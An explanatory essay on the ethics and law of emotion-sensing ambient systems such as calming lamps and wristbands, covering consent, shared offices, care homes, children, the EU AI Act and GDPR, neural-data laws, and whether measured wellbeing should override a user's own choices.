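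To test it, they described imaginary music and news services that detect joy, anger, sadness or excitement. Each person judged four scenarios, either with or without a contract. Of 125 responses, 64 were complete. On a scale from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), people rated their privacy at 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one. They were not significantly more willing to use the services with a contract.

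The contract group also read that the data was anonymous, that only members of the service could see it, and that the system had followed the contract during a month of use. These reassurances, rather than the contract itself, may explain people's responses. The reported statistics are also consistent with an analysis that treated 256 ratings (64 people × 4 scenarios) as if they came from 256 people, which would overstate the certainty of the results. The contract covered what the service would measure and do with the data, but not how its recommendations might affect the listener's mood. A contract for the lamp would most need to cover its effects on mood.

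In *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology*, Timmer, Kool and van Est (2015) argue that user and provider should agree on the goal of the persuasion. They note that when technology works in the background, there are fewer natural moments to ask for consent. They consider persuasion most troubling when use is compulsory and the person doesn't share the goal.

Agreement on the goal suits a learning system because the goal can stay the same while the actions change. It also gives Marta something to hold the maker to. But they might agree on "less stress" while the software rewards a lower pulse, so they need to agree on the measure as well. The system may also be used for other goals. Timmer and colleagues describe a truck-tracking system that helps drivers save fuel but also lets fleet managers monitor their breaks. And a shared goal doesn't justify every method,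 since Marta can want to be calm without wanting the lamp to mislead her about her heartbeat.

### Agreeing to be misled

Some devices may need to mislead people to work, as the EmotionCheck wristband perhaps does. Research ethics has rules for similar cases. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, a US national commission thought researchers might withhold information only if the study required it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was a plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. The commission warned against confusing cases where disclosure would ruin the study with cases where it would only inconvenience the researcher.

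Authorized deception adds a step in which researchers tell people beforehand that they will be misled about some part of the study, without saying which, and ask whether they agree. Those who agree consent to the deception in general, though they can't consent to its details.

This would suit the trials of false heartbeats better than it would suit a product, because researchers can explain the deception when a trial ends. A wristband that works only while its wearer believes something false would stop working after such an explanation. Its maker would also struggle to show that the deception is necessary, since nobody has yet tested an honest version.

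But concealment can serve the occupant. Marta could agree to an eight-week trial in which the lamp changes on a schedule unrelated to her pulse for four randomly chosen weeks, and the app shows her which weeks those were only at the end. She would then learn whether the sensor makes any difference to her, without her expectations affecting the result. The concealment is temporary, she chose it, and it gives her better information for her next decision.

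### Can consent carry this much weight?

Many privacy scholars doubt that better procedures would be enough for valid consent. *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) summarizes the case against relying on notices and choices. Most people don't read privacy policies, struggle to understand them when they try, and don't have time to read them all. Some services are so hard to do without that people can't realistically refuse, and others trick people into agreeing. Seymour and colleagues call it "consent theatre" when companies design the process to make people click "accept".

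The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the approach "privacy self-management" and argues that it would fail even for careful, well-informed people. Too many organizations collect data for anyone to deal with each one. The harm often comes later, when somebody combines data that looked harmless on its own. A pulse record might seem trivial to Marta until an insurer combines it with her sleep and shopping records.

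Hutton and Henderson cite Solove's objection that paternalistic rules, under which the state decides for everyone, would stop people from consenting to uses of their data that benefit them. Banning responsive lamps would protect Marta from Friday's decision, but it would also take the choice away from someone who had thought it over and wanted a lamp.

Another reply is to lower the standard for valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer's view that consent can be legitimate if researchers treated a person fairly and gave her a proper opportunity to understand, even if she didn't use it. That seems right for someone who ignores a clear notice that takes half a minute to read. It gives much less support to a maker whose own engineers can't say what the lamp will do next month, because the user had no opportunity to understand.

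Solove's argument also applies less well to systems that change people than to systems that measure them. Marta can't see what distant companies do with her pulse data, but she can switch the lamp off for a fortnight and compare. People can rarely test what they agreed to in a privacy policy so directly. The lamp's effect on her judgement makes her test less reliable, so breaks and advance limits matter more here than longer notices.

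*Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* argues that respect for autonomy requires more than consent, since autonomy includes the capacity to govern oneself as well as the right to give permission. A lamp could stay within every limit Marta set and still leave her less able to calm herself without it, which would harm her even if she had signed a consent form.

It therefore makes sense to rely less on consent. Whether or not the buyer reads anything, every lamp could have a physical off switch, a limit on how dark it can go during working hours, and a learning function that is off by default. Marta would then have to decide only whether she wants the lamp, what it is for, and what limits to set on it.

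## Who can consent in offices, care homes and shared rooms, and what does the law require?

Marta bought her own lamp and works alone under it, so a switch and a few limits solve much of the consent problem. In an office or a care home, somebody else usually chooses the lights, and they affect several people.

Suppose four people share an office. Ines gets migraines, so she wants 200 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) on her desk and can't tolerate more than 300. One colleague prefers 450 and another prefers 500. Tom has poor eyesight, so he wants 850 and struggles to read below 700.

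| Rule | Resulting light | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four preferences | 500 lux | Ines and Tom |
| Majority vote | Between 450 and 500 lux | Ines and Tom |
| Change only if nobody objects | Usually stays as it was | Whoever dislikes the present level |
| Dim ceiling and personal desk lamps | 200 to 850 lux, depending on the desk | Almost nobody |

Averaging people's requests gives them a reason to exaggerate. If Tom asked for 1,250 lux, the average would rise to 600. A closed-loop system that averages body signals has a similar flaw, because the person whose pulse reacts most strongly affects the lighting most, whether or not she minds the most. Exaggerating wouldn't help Tom in a vote, but he and Ines would lose every vote for as long as they shared the room.

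A veto protects people from changes they haven't agreed to. But no brightness level suits both Ines and Tom, so each would block the other's changes, and the light would stay at the level chosen by whoever set it originally. A veto works better for sensing than for brightness, because each person can refuse to wear a wristband without stopping anyone else from reading.

Personal zones solve most of the problem for light. If the ceiling provides 200 lux, the other three need desk lamps that add 250, 300 and 650 lux. If 5% of each lamp's light reached Ines's desk, she would get another 60 lux and stay under her limit. Music from a loudspeaker and the temperature of a room are much harder to divide.

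Engineers are already designing ambient systems for groups. Ohio State University offers companies the *Adaptive Multi-User Biofeedback Ambience Control Platform*, a closed-loop system that pursues "predefined or learned well-being objectives" for one person or a group. It can use central or distributed control, so it could in principle run one shared setting or separate zones. The university says the system responds to a group's "collective needs", but its description gives no rule for occupants whose needs conflict.

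A controller with a learned objective could settle such conflicts without anyone choosing a rule. Suppose dimming the room lowers three people's pulses by 2 beats a minute each and raises the fourth person's by 5. The total falls by 1, so a controller that minimizes the total will dim the room and leave the fourth person worse off. The operator should therefore have to publish the rule, and the controller should track the worst-off occupant as well as the total.

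### Why an employee's yes may not be free

An employee who refuses a wristband may worry about her next review, even if her manager never threatens her. Knowing that he can see who is wearing one is enough to put pressure on her, and so is a colleague's complaint that the lights work badly because she opted out. A small reward for taking part adds to the pressure, because everyone who refuses goes without it.

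In 2023, researchers at the University of Michigan published two studies of what workers think about software that infers emotions. In one of them, *Emotion AI at Work*, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw such software as a deep violation of their privacy. The researchers found that it could pressure people to display the feelings an employer wants, and that workers might also fake emotions to keep their real feelings private.

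*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Shanley Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analyses written answers from 395 American adults. Some hoped employers would use the technology to support their wellbeing or reduce bias, but worries about their health, their jobs and discrimination outweighed these hopes. Some expected to fake their emotions or quit.

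Most of these people were only imagining the technology, and they were asked about emotion-sensing in general. They might be less suspicious of a lamp that calms people and reports nothing to managers. Still, their answers suggest that any such lamp could cause the stress it responds to, because the sensor may make workers tense if they expect their employer to read their pulse.

Makers also promote emotion sensing at work as a way to help employees. Katirai (2023), in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, reviewed 43 articles and found claims that employers could use it to protect mental health and detect harassment. The review also lists employment among the settings where errors and misuse can do serious harm. An employer who wants to find harassment could survey staff anonymously instead of monitoring their heartbeats.

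Agreement by a union or works council can help, because it gives workers a say over the goal, the data and the penalties for misuse, which a lone employee can seldom negotiate. But a collective agreement doesn't mean that Ines herself is willing to have her mood adjusted, so she would still need to be able to refuse without being punished.

### Residents who can't easily do without it

A care home resident may depend on the building's technology in daily life. *Healthy and Happy?* (Hartmann, Rubeis and Primc, 2024) examined 15 systems that recognize emotions in "ambient assisted living", where sensors in the home help older or disabled people live more independently. Seven of the systems also intervened, in one case by changing the light.

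That system hides sensors in a couch, infers emotion from how people sit and move, and adjusts a lamp. Its designers avoided cameras so that nobody could identify the people on the couch. This protects privacy but makes refusal harder to respect, because the system can't identify a resident who objected and switch off when they sit down. Visitors may not know about the sensors.

Another system uses wristbands to estimate the emotions of groups of nursing home residents and reschedules their activities. Its designers wanted to minimize interaction with residents because they considered it intrusive. But staff also find out whether residents agree by asking them what they would like to do.

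Hartmann and colleagues' main objection is that many unpleasant emotions are appropriate. A resident may be grieving for her husband, or angry that she can no longer wash without help. These feelings show her what matters in her life, and research suggests that accepting them is healthier than suppressing them. If the system alerts a nurse whenever the resident seems sad, she may start hiding her sadness to be left alone.

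They also point out that changing the light or music is fairly harmless and "probably not very effective", which makes it hard to justify collecting intimate data for it. A care home could run warm evening light on a timer without collecting any data. They warn that an operator who has installed the sensors can later replace the gentle response with a more invasive one.

The analysis is limited because it rests on 15 technical papers rather than interviews with residents, and it excludes systems that detect only stress, which include many of the simplest lamps. Hartmann and colleagues also leave open whether people with dementia could benefit. Someone who can't describe her distress might gain more from a sensor than an office worker who can.

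A resident with dementia may be able to consent at some times of day but not at others. When she can't decide, the person with legal authority to decide for her should go by what she would have wanted, and staff should treat it as a refusal if she pushes the wristband away. The home shouldn't decide alone, because it operates the system and calm residents make less work for its staff.

### Children who are still learning to calm down

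Parents usually consent for young children, but a parent who buys a calming lamp may mainly want a quiet evening. Anyone who consents for a child should act in the child's interests, including her future interests as an adult.

Antle and Kitson (2021), in *1,2,3,4 tell me how to grow more*, discuss how "biowearables", worn devices that sense the body, might affect children over many years. They worry about a child's sense of who she is, her autonomy, her ability to act for herself, and whom she trusts to tell her about herself. A child whose device rewards a low heart rate or minimal stress learns to treat these as the right targets, though they may not be right for her.

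Antle and Kitson illustrate this with a fictional app called Healthy Tummy, which analyses a girl's gut bacteria and advises her what to eat. The advice makes her anxious. The app detects her anxiety and recommends more mindfulness exercises, and she begins to restrict her food and develops anorexia. They call the scenario extreme and acknowledge that few studies of actual use exist. The scenario shows how harm could arise but doesn't establish its likelihood.

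An ambient lamp may do less damage to a child's self-image than biofeedback, because it gives her no score to worry about. But it could do more damage to her ability to calm herself, because the lamp calms her before she has a chance to try. Antle had earlier taken the opposite approach, developing an EEG headset that gave young children living in poverty feedback so they could practise regulating their own state. Biofeedback is therefore the better starting point for children, provided they can take the headset off when they want to.

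### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some forms of manipulation. The ban applies to techniques that work beyond a person's awareness or are purposely manipulative or deceptive, if they substantially impair her ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

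Most calming lamps would fall outside this ban. Marta lost a few pages of work, which is hardly significant harm. But the ban could apply if a company that may miss its payroll used AI to calm its staff without their knowledge, and they put off looking for other work and lost a month's wages. The Act covers techniques that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so the company couldn't defend itself merely by saying it meant well.

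The second ban is much more likely to apply to an office lamp. It forbids selling or using AI systems for inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Workplaces and education are two of the four markets that Ohio State lists for its platform.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret both exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. The employer must have an explicit need, look for less intrusive alternatives, and use the data for nothing else. Neither exception covers detecting burnout or depression among staff or measuring their general wellbeing.

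The ban covers only AI, and the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the Act) exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A formula written by its designers determines when Calmables warms the ear, so that part of the system probably isn't AI under the Act. A lamp that learns its own rule would count as AI. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is unpredictability, but an employer could intrude just as much with a fixed heart-rate threshold of 75 beats a minute.

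### Are stress, fatigue and focus emotions?

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI for identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The European Commission counts heartbeats, EEG and the way people type as biometric data. The recital on emotions lists eleven examples, such as anger, excitement and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but it doesn't mention stress or focus.

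The European Commission's guidelines suggest that the ban covers stress. They state that general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify for the health and safety exceptions, and stress would need no exception if it were outside the ban. That makes it hard for a maker to argue that stress is a physical state because it involves a faster heartbeat and sweaty palms. One example in the guidelines is less clear, because it describes measuring "anxiety based on measured stress levels", which could mean that stress is the evidence and anxiety the emotion. A cautious employer should still treat a stress score as banned.

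Researchers also count calm as an emotional state. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes relaxation as pleasant and low in arousal, and lists EEG, heart signals and skin conductance as inputs for recognizing emotions. Renaming a stress score a "calm score" would therefore change little.

The recital excludes fatigue by name and gives the example of a system that warns tired pilots or drivers. An office lamp that brightens when workers seem drowsy is probably outside the ban too. But it is difficult to limit the lamp to detecting fatigue, because a pulse sensor can't always distinguish a tired worker from a bored one, and the guidelines treat boredom as an emotion.

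**Focus.** The European Commission says that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention", and it mentions lack of concentration at work alongside stress, although concentration isn't an emotion in everyday language. It allows software that tracks where students look during an online exam, as long as it infers no emotions. Counting typing errors might be lawful for the same reason, but a focus score from an EEG headset probably isn't.

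The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act more narrowly, especially on focus. The European Commission says that observing a smile isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. By the same logic, recording a pulse of 90 would be allowed, but concluding that someone is stressed would not. This leaves a gap, because a controller could learn that amber light lowers pulses without ever calculating a stress score, and its maker could claim that it infers no emotion.

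That claim would be weak if the maker advertised the lamp as calming, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. But the gap matters, because workers find it even harder to question a controller that has no readable estimate of anyone's state than one that has a score.

The guidelines define the workplace broadly enough to include some self-employed people, so a lamp that infers Marta's stress while she translates might be banned. Yet the ban exists because employers have power over workers, and nobody has such power over Marta. The European Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach the personnel department or affect her job. A lamp that serves only its owner could be defended on similar grounds, though the guidelines don't discuss this case.

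### Which duties apply in December 2026?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act this summer. It left the two bans in force but postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition outside work and education.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating | 2 August 2026 |
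| High-risk duties for emotion recognition, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties will reach consumer products. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify AI in smartwatches as high-risk if it detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate. The draft's reasons include that such systems have limited reliability and that emotional expression varies even within one person.

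Under the amended Act, the duties cover a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A maker could sell a learning lamp in November 2027 and argue that its design stays the same however much its behaviour changes. Since the behaviour is what affects the occupant, regulators should decide before the deadline whether a change in behaviour counts as a change in design.

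Until then, the duty to inform is the main protection for people in homes, shops and care homes. It applies only to those who use the system professionally, so a care home has to tell its residents and their visitors, but Marta doesn't have to tell her sister. The European Commission (2026) explains that the notice must reach everyone exposed, including children, no later than their first exposure. It can be a sign at the entrance, an icon or a spoken message.

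Under the Act, this notice can tell people less than valid consent would require. The operator has to tell people that emotion recognition is running, but not why. A resident could read the sign and still not know that the lamp is meant to calm her. The European Commission also stresses that giving notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, so an employer can't avoid the workplace ban by putting up a poster.

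Care homes come under two sets of rules because residents live there and staff work there. A system that reads residents' emotions falls outside the workplace ban, but the European Commission expects operators to take steps to avoid screening employees. This is easy with wristbands, but a couch or camera may also collect data on a nurse who sits down beside a resident.

### Consent and health data under the GDPR

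The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data whether or not a system uses AI. A system that relies on a hand-written pulse threshold may fall outside the AI Act, but a company that records pulse readings linked to individuals must still comply with the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The law's recitals warn against relying on consent where one side has much more power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers employees' consent valid only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no bad consequences. Its example is a film crew working in part of an office, where staff who don't want to appear can use equivalent desks elsewhere. An employer could do the same by offering equally good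 desks with ordinary lamps.

The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, which it defines broadly enough to include information about a person's physical or mental state. A pulse record that an employer keeps to estimate stress very probably qualifies. The employer then needs the worker's explicit consent or one of a few listed exceptions, such as occupational medicine under professional secrecy, and cannot rely on its general business interests alone.

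The European Commission notes that the AI Act's definition of "biometric data", unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data can identify a particular person. A heartbeat may therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act but only as health data under the GDPR.

The Commission adds in a footnote that data protection law will also require consent for systems allowed under the medical or safety exception. This is a problem for employers, because regulators doubt that employees can usually give consent. Employers can address this by offering a real alternative, as with the film crew, or by relying on a specific legal duty to protect workers' safety.

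For online services that rely on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's permission for children under 16, though countries can lower the age to 13. This rule covers who may give permission to process a child's data, but it doesn't address Antle and Kitson's worry about how years of use might shape the child.

### Neural data in the United States, Chile and UNESCO's recommendation

The United States has no national law like the GDPR, so protection depends on the state and often on the type of sensor. Illinois's strict 2008 biometric privacy law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, face or hand, but not heartbeats. It requires a written release, which employers can make workers sign as a condition of their job. European regulators would regard that signature as a clear example of consent that isn't freely given.

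Several states have recently added brain data to their privacy laws. California's 2024 amendment protects information obtained by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. This clearly covers data from an EEG headset, but probably not a stress score based on pulse. Skin conductance is borderline because nerves control the sweat glands but the sensor measures the skin.

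Colorado's law, also from 2024, covers both neural and other physiological data, but only when companies use it or intend to use it to identify people, which is rarely necessary for a lamp. Montana and Connecticut have also passed neural-data laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is more useful for pulse data at home because it covers measurements of bodily functions and vital signs, but it doesn't protect people in their role as employees.

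These laws mostly protect data based on its source, but an occupant has more reason to care about what the data reveals and what the system does to her. If a pulse sensor and an EEG headset lead to the same guess about her mood and the same change in lighting, it is odd for the law to protect her from only one of them.

Chile went further and amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company stored his brain data in its cloud and kept it in anonymized form for research. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms.

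In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that using the data for research required specific consent, which he had not given by buying the product and accepting its general terms. It also called for the authorities to examine the headset. The ruling supports requiring separate permission for each use. But it concerned a device that recorded brain activity, so it leaves open how a court would rule on one that changes a person's mood.

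UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, warns against monitoring employees' productivity or building profiles of them, and insists on explicit consent. It also addresses other body data that can reveal mental states, which could include a pulse. The recommendation isn't binding, so it protects office workers only if their governments turn it into law.

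### One office, several lighting systems

Suppose an employer in Dublin gives 40 office workers wristbands that record pulse and skin conductance. Software learns to estimate their stress and dims the ceiling lights when the average rises. The employer has put up a clear notice, and all 40 have signed a consent form.

This system is almost certainly unlawful because it uses AI to infer emotions from biometric data at work, and general stress reduction is neither a medical nor a safety reason. Signed consent doesn't make it lawful, because the ban has no exception for consent. Averaging the results doesn't either, because the software estimates each person's stress before it calculates the average.

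The employer could change the design, with different results.

| Design | Likely position in the EU now |
|---|---|
| The same system, with a "focus score" in place of stress | Banned, if courts follow the Commission |
| A stress monitor used only while staff handle dangerous chemicals | Possible under the safety exception, with strict limits on the data |
| A fixed pulse threshold, written by an engineer | Probably outside the AI Act, but hard to justify under the GDPR |
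| A worker's own sensor and desk lamp, with no data reaching the employer | Uncertain, but much easier to defend |
| Lights that follow the time of day | Lawful |
| A dial at each desk | Lawful |

Some of the 40 may sincerely want lights that respond to their stress, and the ban prevents their employer from providing them even if nobody feels pressured. But no trial has yet shown that the sensor adds any benefit, and the employer can give Ines 200 lux and Tom 850 by buying desk lamps.

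## When measured wellbeing and a person's own choice conflict, which should prevail?

A dial at each desk lets people judge for themselves which light is good for them. A closed-loop system works towards a goal somebody set in advance, so a person's readings can improve even while she keeps undoing its changes.

Suppose Nadia rents a flat with lights that respond to her wristband. She knows how they work and agreed to try them, but the lighting company set their goal of lowering her stress score. Over eight weeks, her average score falls from 50 to 44 out of 100, while the mood rating she gives each evening still averages 6.4 out of 10. About three times a day, she turns the lights back up. An engineer at the company concludes that the system is working and proposes making it ignore her overrides while her score is high.

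### What is calm good for?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing, broadly how well a person's life is going, into three main kinds: hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

Hedonists think wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its intensity and duration. By this standard, Nadia's lights have not measurably improved her wellbeing, because her mood is the same and a slower pulse is not a pleasure. Makers of calming lamps may prefer Epicurus's view that happiness is tranquillity, but tranquillity is also a feeling, so a slower pulse alone is not enough.

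Critics of Bentham ask us to choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live for any length of time. If wellbeing is the total amount of pleasure, as Bentham held, a long enough oyster life must be better, yet many people would refuse it however long it lasted. A system that aimed only at mild, lasting contentment would face the same objection.

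Desire theorists hold that a person is better off when she gets what she wants. Nadia wants brighter light now, but she also wanted less stress when she accepted the system, so they need a way to rank her desires. Derek Parfit showed that they can't just add up the satisfied ones. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. If every satisfied desire made life better, it would be good to become addicted. A tenant who came to need amber light every evening would be in a similar position to the addict.

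Many desire theorists give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to what a person would want if she were fully informed. The second idea explains why staying may not be best for an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay because he can't imagine any other life. But John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, and others take the example as a reason to reject the theory.

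Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Calm might help Nadia to be a better friend or design a better building, but the company would have to measure those things to find out whether it did. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist. Hybrid theorists reply that the items benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them.

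The philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed a fourth view in 1996, that wellbeing is authentic happiness. A person must be satisfied with her life, and her satisfaction must be informed and her own. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives the example of a woman who is happy because she wrongly believes that her husband adores her, and who therefore lacks wellbeing. Sumner's view explains why hidden mood control is a problem even when it feels pleasant. But the view is hard to apply to ambient systems, since a system that changes Nadia's mood may also change how satisfied she feels with her life.

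None of these theories treats a low stress score as good in itself, so the 12% matters only if it indicates something else. Such scores barely track how stressed people feel in daily life. The 12% could be an early sign of better health, but the company hasn't measured her health. Better health would matter on any of these views because illness causes pain and keeps people from what they want and value.

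### Would you plug in?

The best-known argument that feelings aren't all that matters is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974). The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know they were simulated. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. Nozick concluded that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

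In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay the same, best explains the refusal. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) describes a reversed test in which people imagine learning that their present life is a simulation and decide whether to unplug. Anyone who cares mainly about reality should want to leave. In De Brigard's original experiments with students, about half chose to stay when they were told nothing about their real life. Most stayed if they would be in prison outside the simulation, and about half stayed even if they would be rich artists.

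These results don't prove that the students were biased, because losing everyone they knew would be a good reason not to unplug. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses the objection that philosophers' judgments deserve more weight than survey answers, but this objection would need evidence that experts are less prone to the bias. The experiments weaken Nozick's argument but don't show that hedonism is true.

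Nadia's lights don't simulate anything, so Nozick's followers have no special reason to object to them. They would have more reason to object to the EmotionCheck wristband, which seems to work by giving people a false impression of their own pulse. Status quo bias matters more in Nadia's case. She may be turning the lights up only because she is used to bright rooms, and after a year of dim evenings the same bias might lead her to leave them dim.

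### When is distress worth having?

Even a hedonist can value some unpleasant feelings for their effects. Fear makes a cyclist brake, and anger may get a tenant to complain about a broken boiler. But a feeling can also be fitting, whether or not it is useful. Fear fits danger, anger fits a wrong, and grief fits the loss of someone we love. Grief may achieve nothing, yet few people would want an ambient system to spare them from it at a parent's funeral.

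Whether a feeling fits depends on what it is about. Steinert and Friedrich point out that emotions have an object, such as the person one is angry with, while moods are more diffuse and usually last longer. Vague edginess isn't about anything in particular, so relieving it does less harm than calming someone who has a reason to be upset. A wristband can't distinguish the two states. The psychologist Roddy Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, notes that if a machine records anger without its cause, nobody can judge from the record whether the anger is justified.

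Steinert and Friedrich imagine a flat that adjusts its lighting to calm an angry occupant, and ask how far she is still regulating her own emotions. They think that noticing an emotion and deciding whether to act on it is a crucial part of being a moral agent. Someone who takes a walk, runs a bath or plays music because she is angry has already noticed her anger and decided to do something about it.

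The dispute is old. Cowie describes how the Stoics wanted intellect to rule emotion completely, and how Augustine replied that people who feel no emotion lose their humanity. The Stoics have a better case when distress goes on for months, because researchers have linked lasting stress to depression, poor sleep and heart disease. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 European workers and found that those with job strain, meaning high demands combined with little control over their work, had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. A system that takes decisions away from people could therefore work against its own purpose.

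An appropriate emotion can still do harm if it lasts too long, and an average stress score doesn't show how long it lasted. Suppose two people have a resting score of 30. Over an eight-hour day, one spends an hour at 86 during an argument with a client and the remaining seven hours at 30. The other stays at 37 all day, which gives the same average.

first person: (1 × 86 + 7 × 30) / 8 = 37

second person: (8 × 37) / 8 = 37

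A controller that minimizes the average would treat the two people alike. But the first may have had good reason to be angry, and she recovered. The second never returned to rest, which is closer to the pattern that worries doctors. A better goal for Nadia's lights would be to help her unwind by evening and leave short peaks alone.

### Four ways to weigh benefit against choice

Knowing what is good for Nadia would not settle whether the company may impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism (interfering with people for their own good).

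**Benefit can outweigh choice.** Many countries make drivers wear seat belts because the inconvenience is slight and the injuries they prevent are severe. Welfarists, who think wellbeing is all that ultimately matters, can ask why anyone should respect a choice that leaves the chooser worse off and helps nobody else. But to override Nadia's choice for her benefit, the company has to know what benefits her. Crashes give us good evidence about seat belts, while the company has only a score and Nadia's unchanged mood. The principle also has no obvious limit, since a company with better evidence could use it to justify controlling every evening of her life.

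**A person's choice limits what others may do for her wellbeing.** John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do anything. Knowing far more than Nadia about nutrition would not give a neighbour the right to take over her kitchen, and being correct about her stress would not give the company the right to control her living room. Carnegie Mellon University describes work by London and Heidari on what AI systems need to benefit people meaningfully while avoiding paternalism and domination, which suggests that helping someone should go together with respecting her freedom.

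Treating choice as a constraint doesn't settle which choice counts when a person's choices conflict. Nadia chose the system in March, but at eleven last night she chose bright light. The constraint also gives a passing whim as much protection as a refusal she has thought about for weeks.

**Autonomy is part of wellbeing.** Some objective list theorists count living one's own life, in an informed and reflective way, among the things that make it go well. This explains why Nadia loses something when the company blocks her switch, even if she ends up calmer. Suppose blocking it would add b to her wellbeing each day, and each blocked override would take away c. Blocking three overrides a day is then better for her only if

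b > 3c

Her mood is unchanged, so there is no sign that b is above zero. But a large enough b would justify blocking the switch, which defenders of choice as a constraint find unacceptable. Welfarists may object from the other side that c must be tiny, since nobody's life depends on choosing the brightness of a lamp. But a company that keeps blocking her overrides takes away her final say over her own home, so it would be a mistake to weigh each override as if it concerned only brightness.

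**Interference is acceptable only when judgment is impaired or it serves the person's own goals.** Mill allowed that someone may pull a man back from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him serves his own wishes. This view is attractive because it allows people to be helped without replacing their goals with someone else's.

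Setting aside a person's choice because she is impaired is open to abuse when the operator decides who is impaired. Stress can cloud judgment, but if Nadia's overrides didn't count while her stress score was high, the operator could use a weak sensor to dismiss her objections at exactly the moments when the system acts. "Her own goals" can also become an excuse if the operator works them out from its own theory of what she would want. The operator should have evidence of impairment other than the stress score, and Nadia should have stated the goal herself.

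On the present evidence, all four positions let Nadia override the lights. They come apart if the facts change.

| Position | Trials show that the dimming lowers her blood pressure | She asked for help sleeping, but turns the lights up after midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit can outweigh choice | Block overrides if the health gain exceeds the loss | Block them if she sleeps better |
| Choice is a constraint | Tell her, then let her decide | Remind her of her request, then let her decide |
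| Autonomy is part of wellbeing | Depends on the size of the gain | A short delay may be worth its cost |
| Only impaired judgment or her own goals | Tell her, then let her decide | A short delay, if she agreed to one |

The first column shows how much a company can do without force. If dimming really lowers her blood pressure, telling her so will often be enough, because she presumably wants to stay healthy. Blocking the switch would be necessary only if she heard the evidence and still refused, which is when the case for respecting her choice is strongest. The second column is harder because two of her own choices conflict. It seems defensible to enforce a ten-minute delay she set up herself, but not to lock the switch.

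### Is an override an error?

An engineer who counts overrides as errors will try to reduce them. Suppose the system dims Nadia's lights 30 times a day, and she notices only 12 of the changes and overrides three. She has rejected a quarter of the changes she had a chance to reject, and the other 18 provide no evidence of what she wants. Counting all 30 would make the system look 90% successful.

An override can be strong evidence that a change was wrong. Suppose the company is 70% confident that any given dimming is one she would want on reflection. When she notices a change, she overrides 10% of the ones she would want and 60% of the ones she wouldn't. After an override, the chance that she would have wanted the change is

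(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%

The company should therefore drop from 70% confidence to 28%. If she notices a change and leaves it alone, the figure rises to 84%.

The calculation doesn't show why she turned the lights up. She may have needed to see a drawing, or the system may have mistaken the effects of coffee for stress. She may dislike having a company manage her mood. Each reason calls for a different change, and the last may call for removing the system. The company could ask her a single optional question about one override in five. The next morning, it could ask whether she was glad she had turned the lights up. If she often says no, some overrides may be impulses that work against her own aims.

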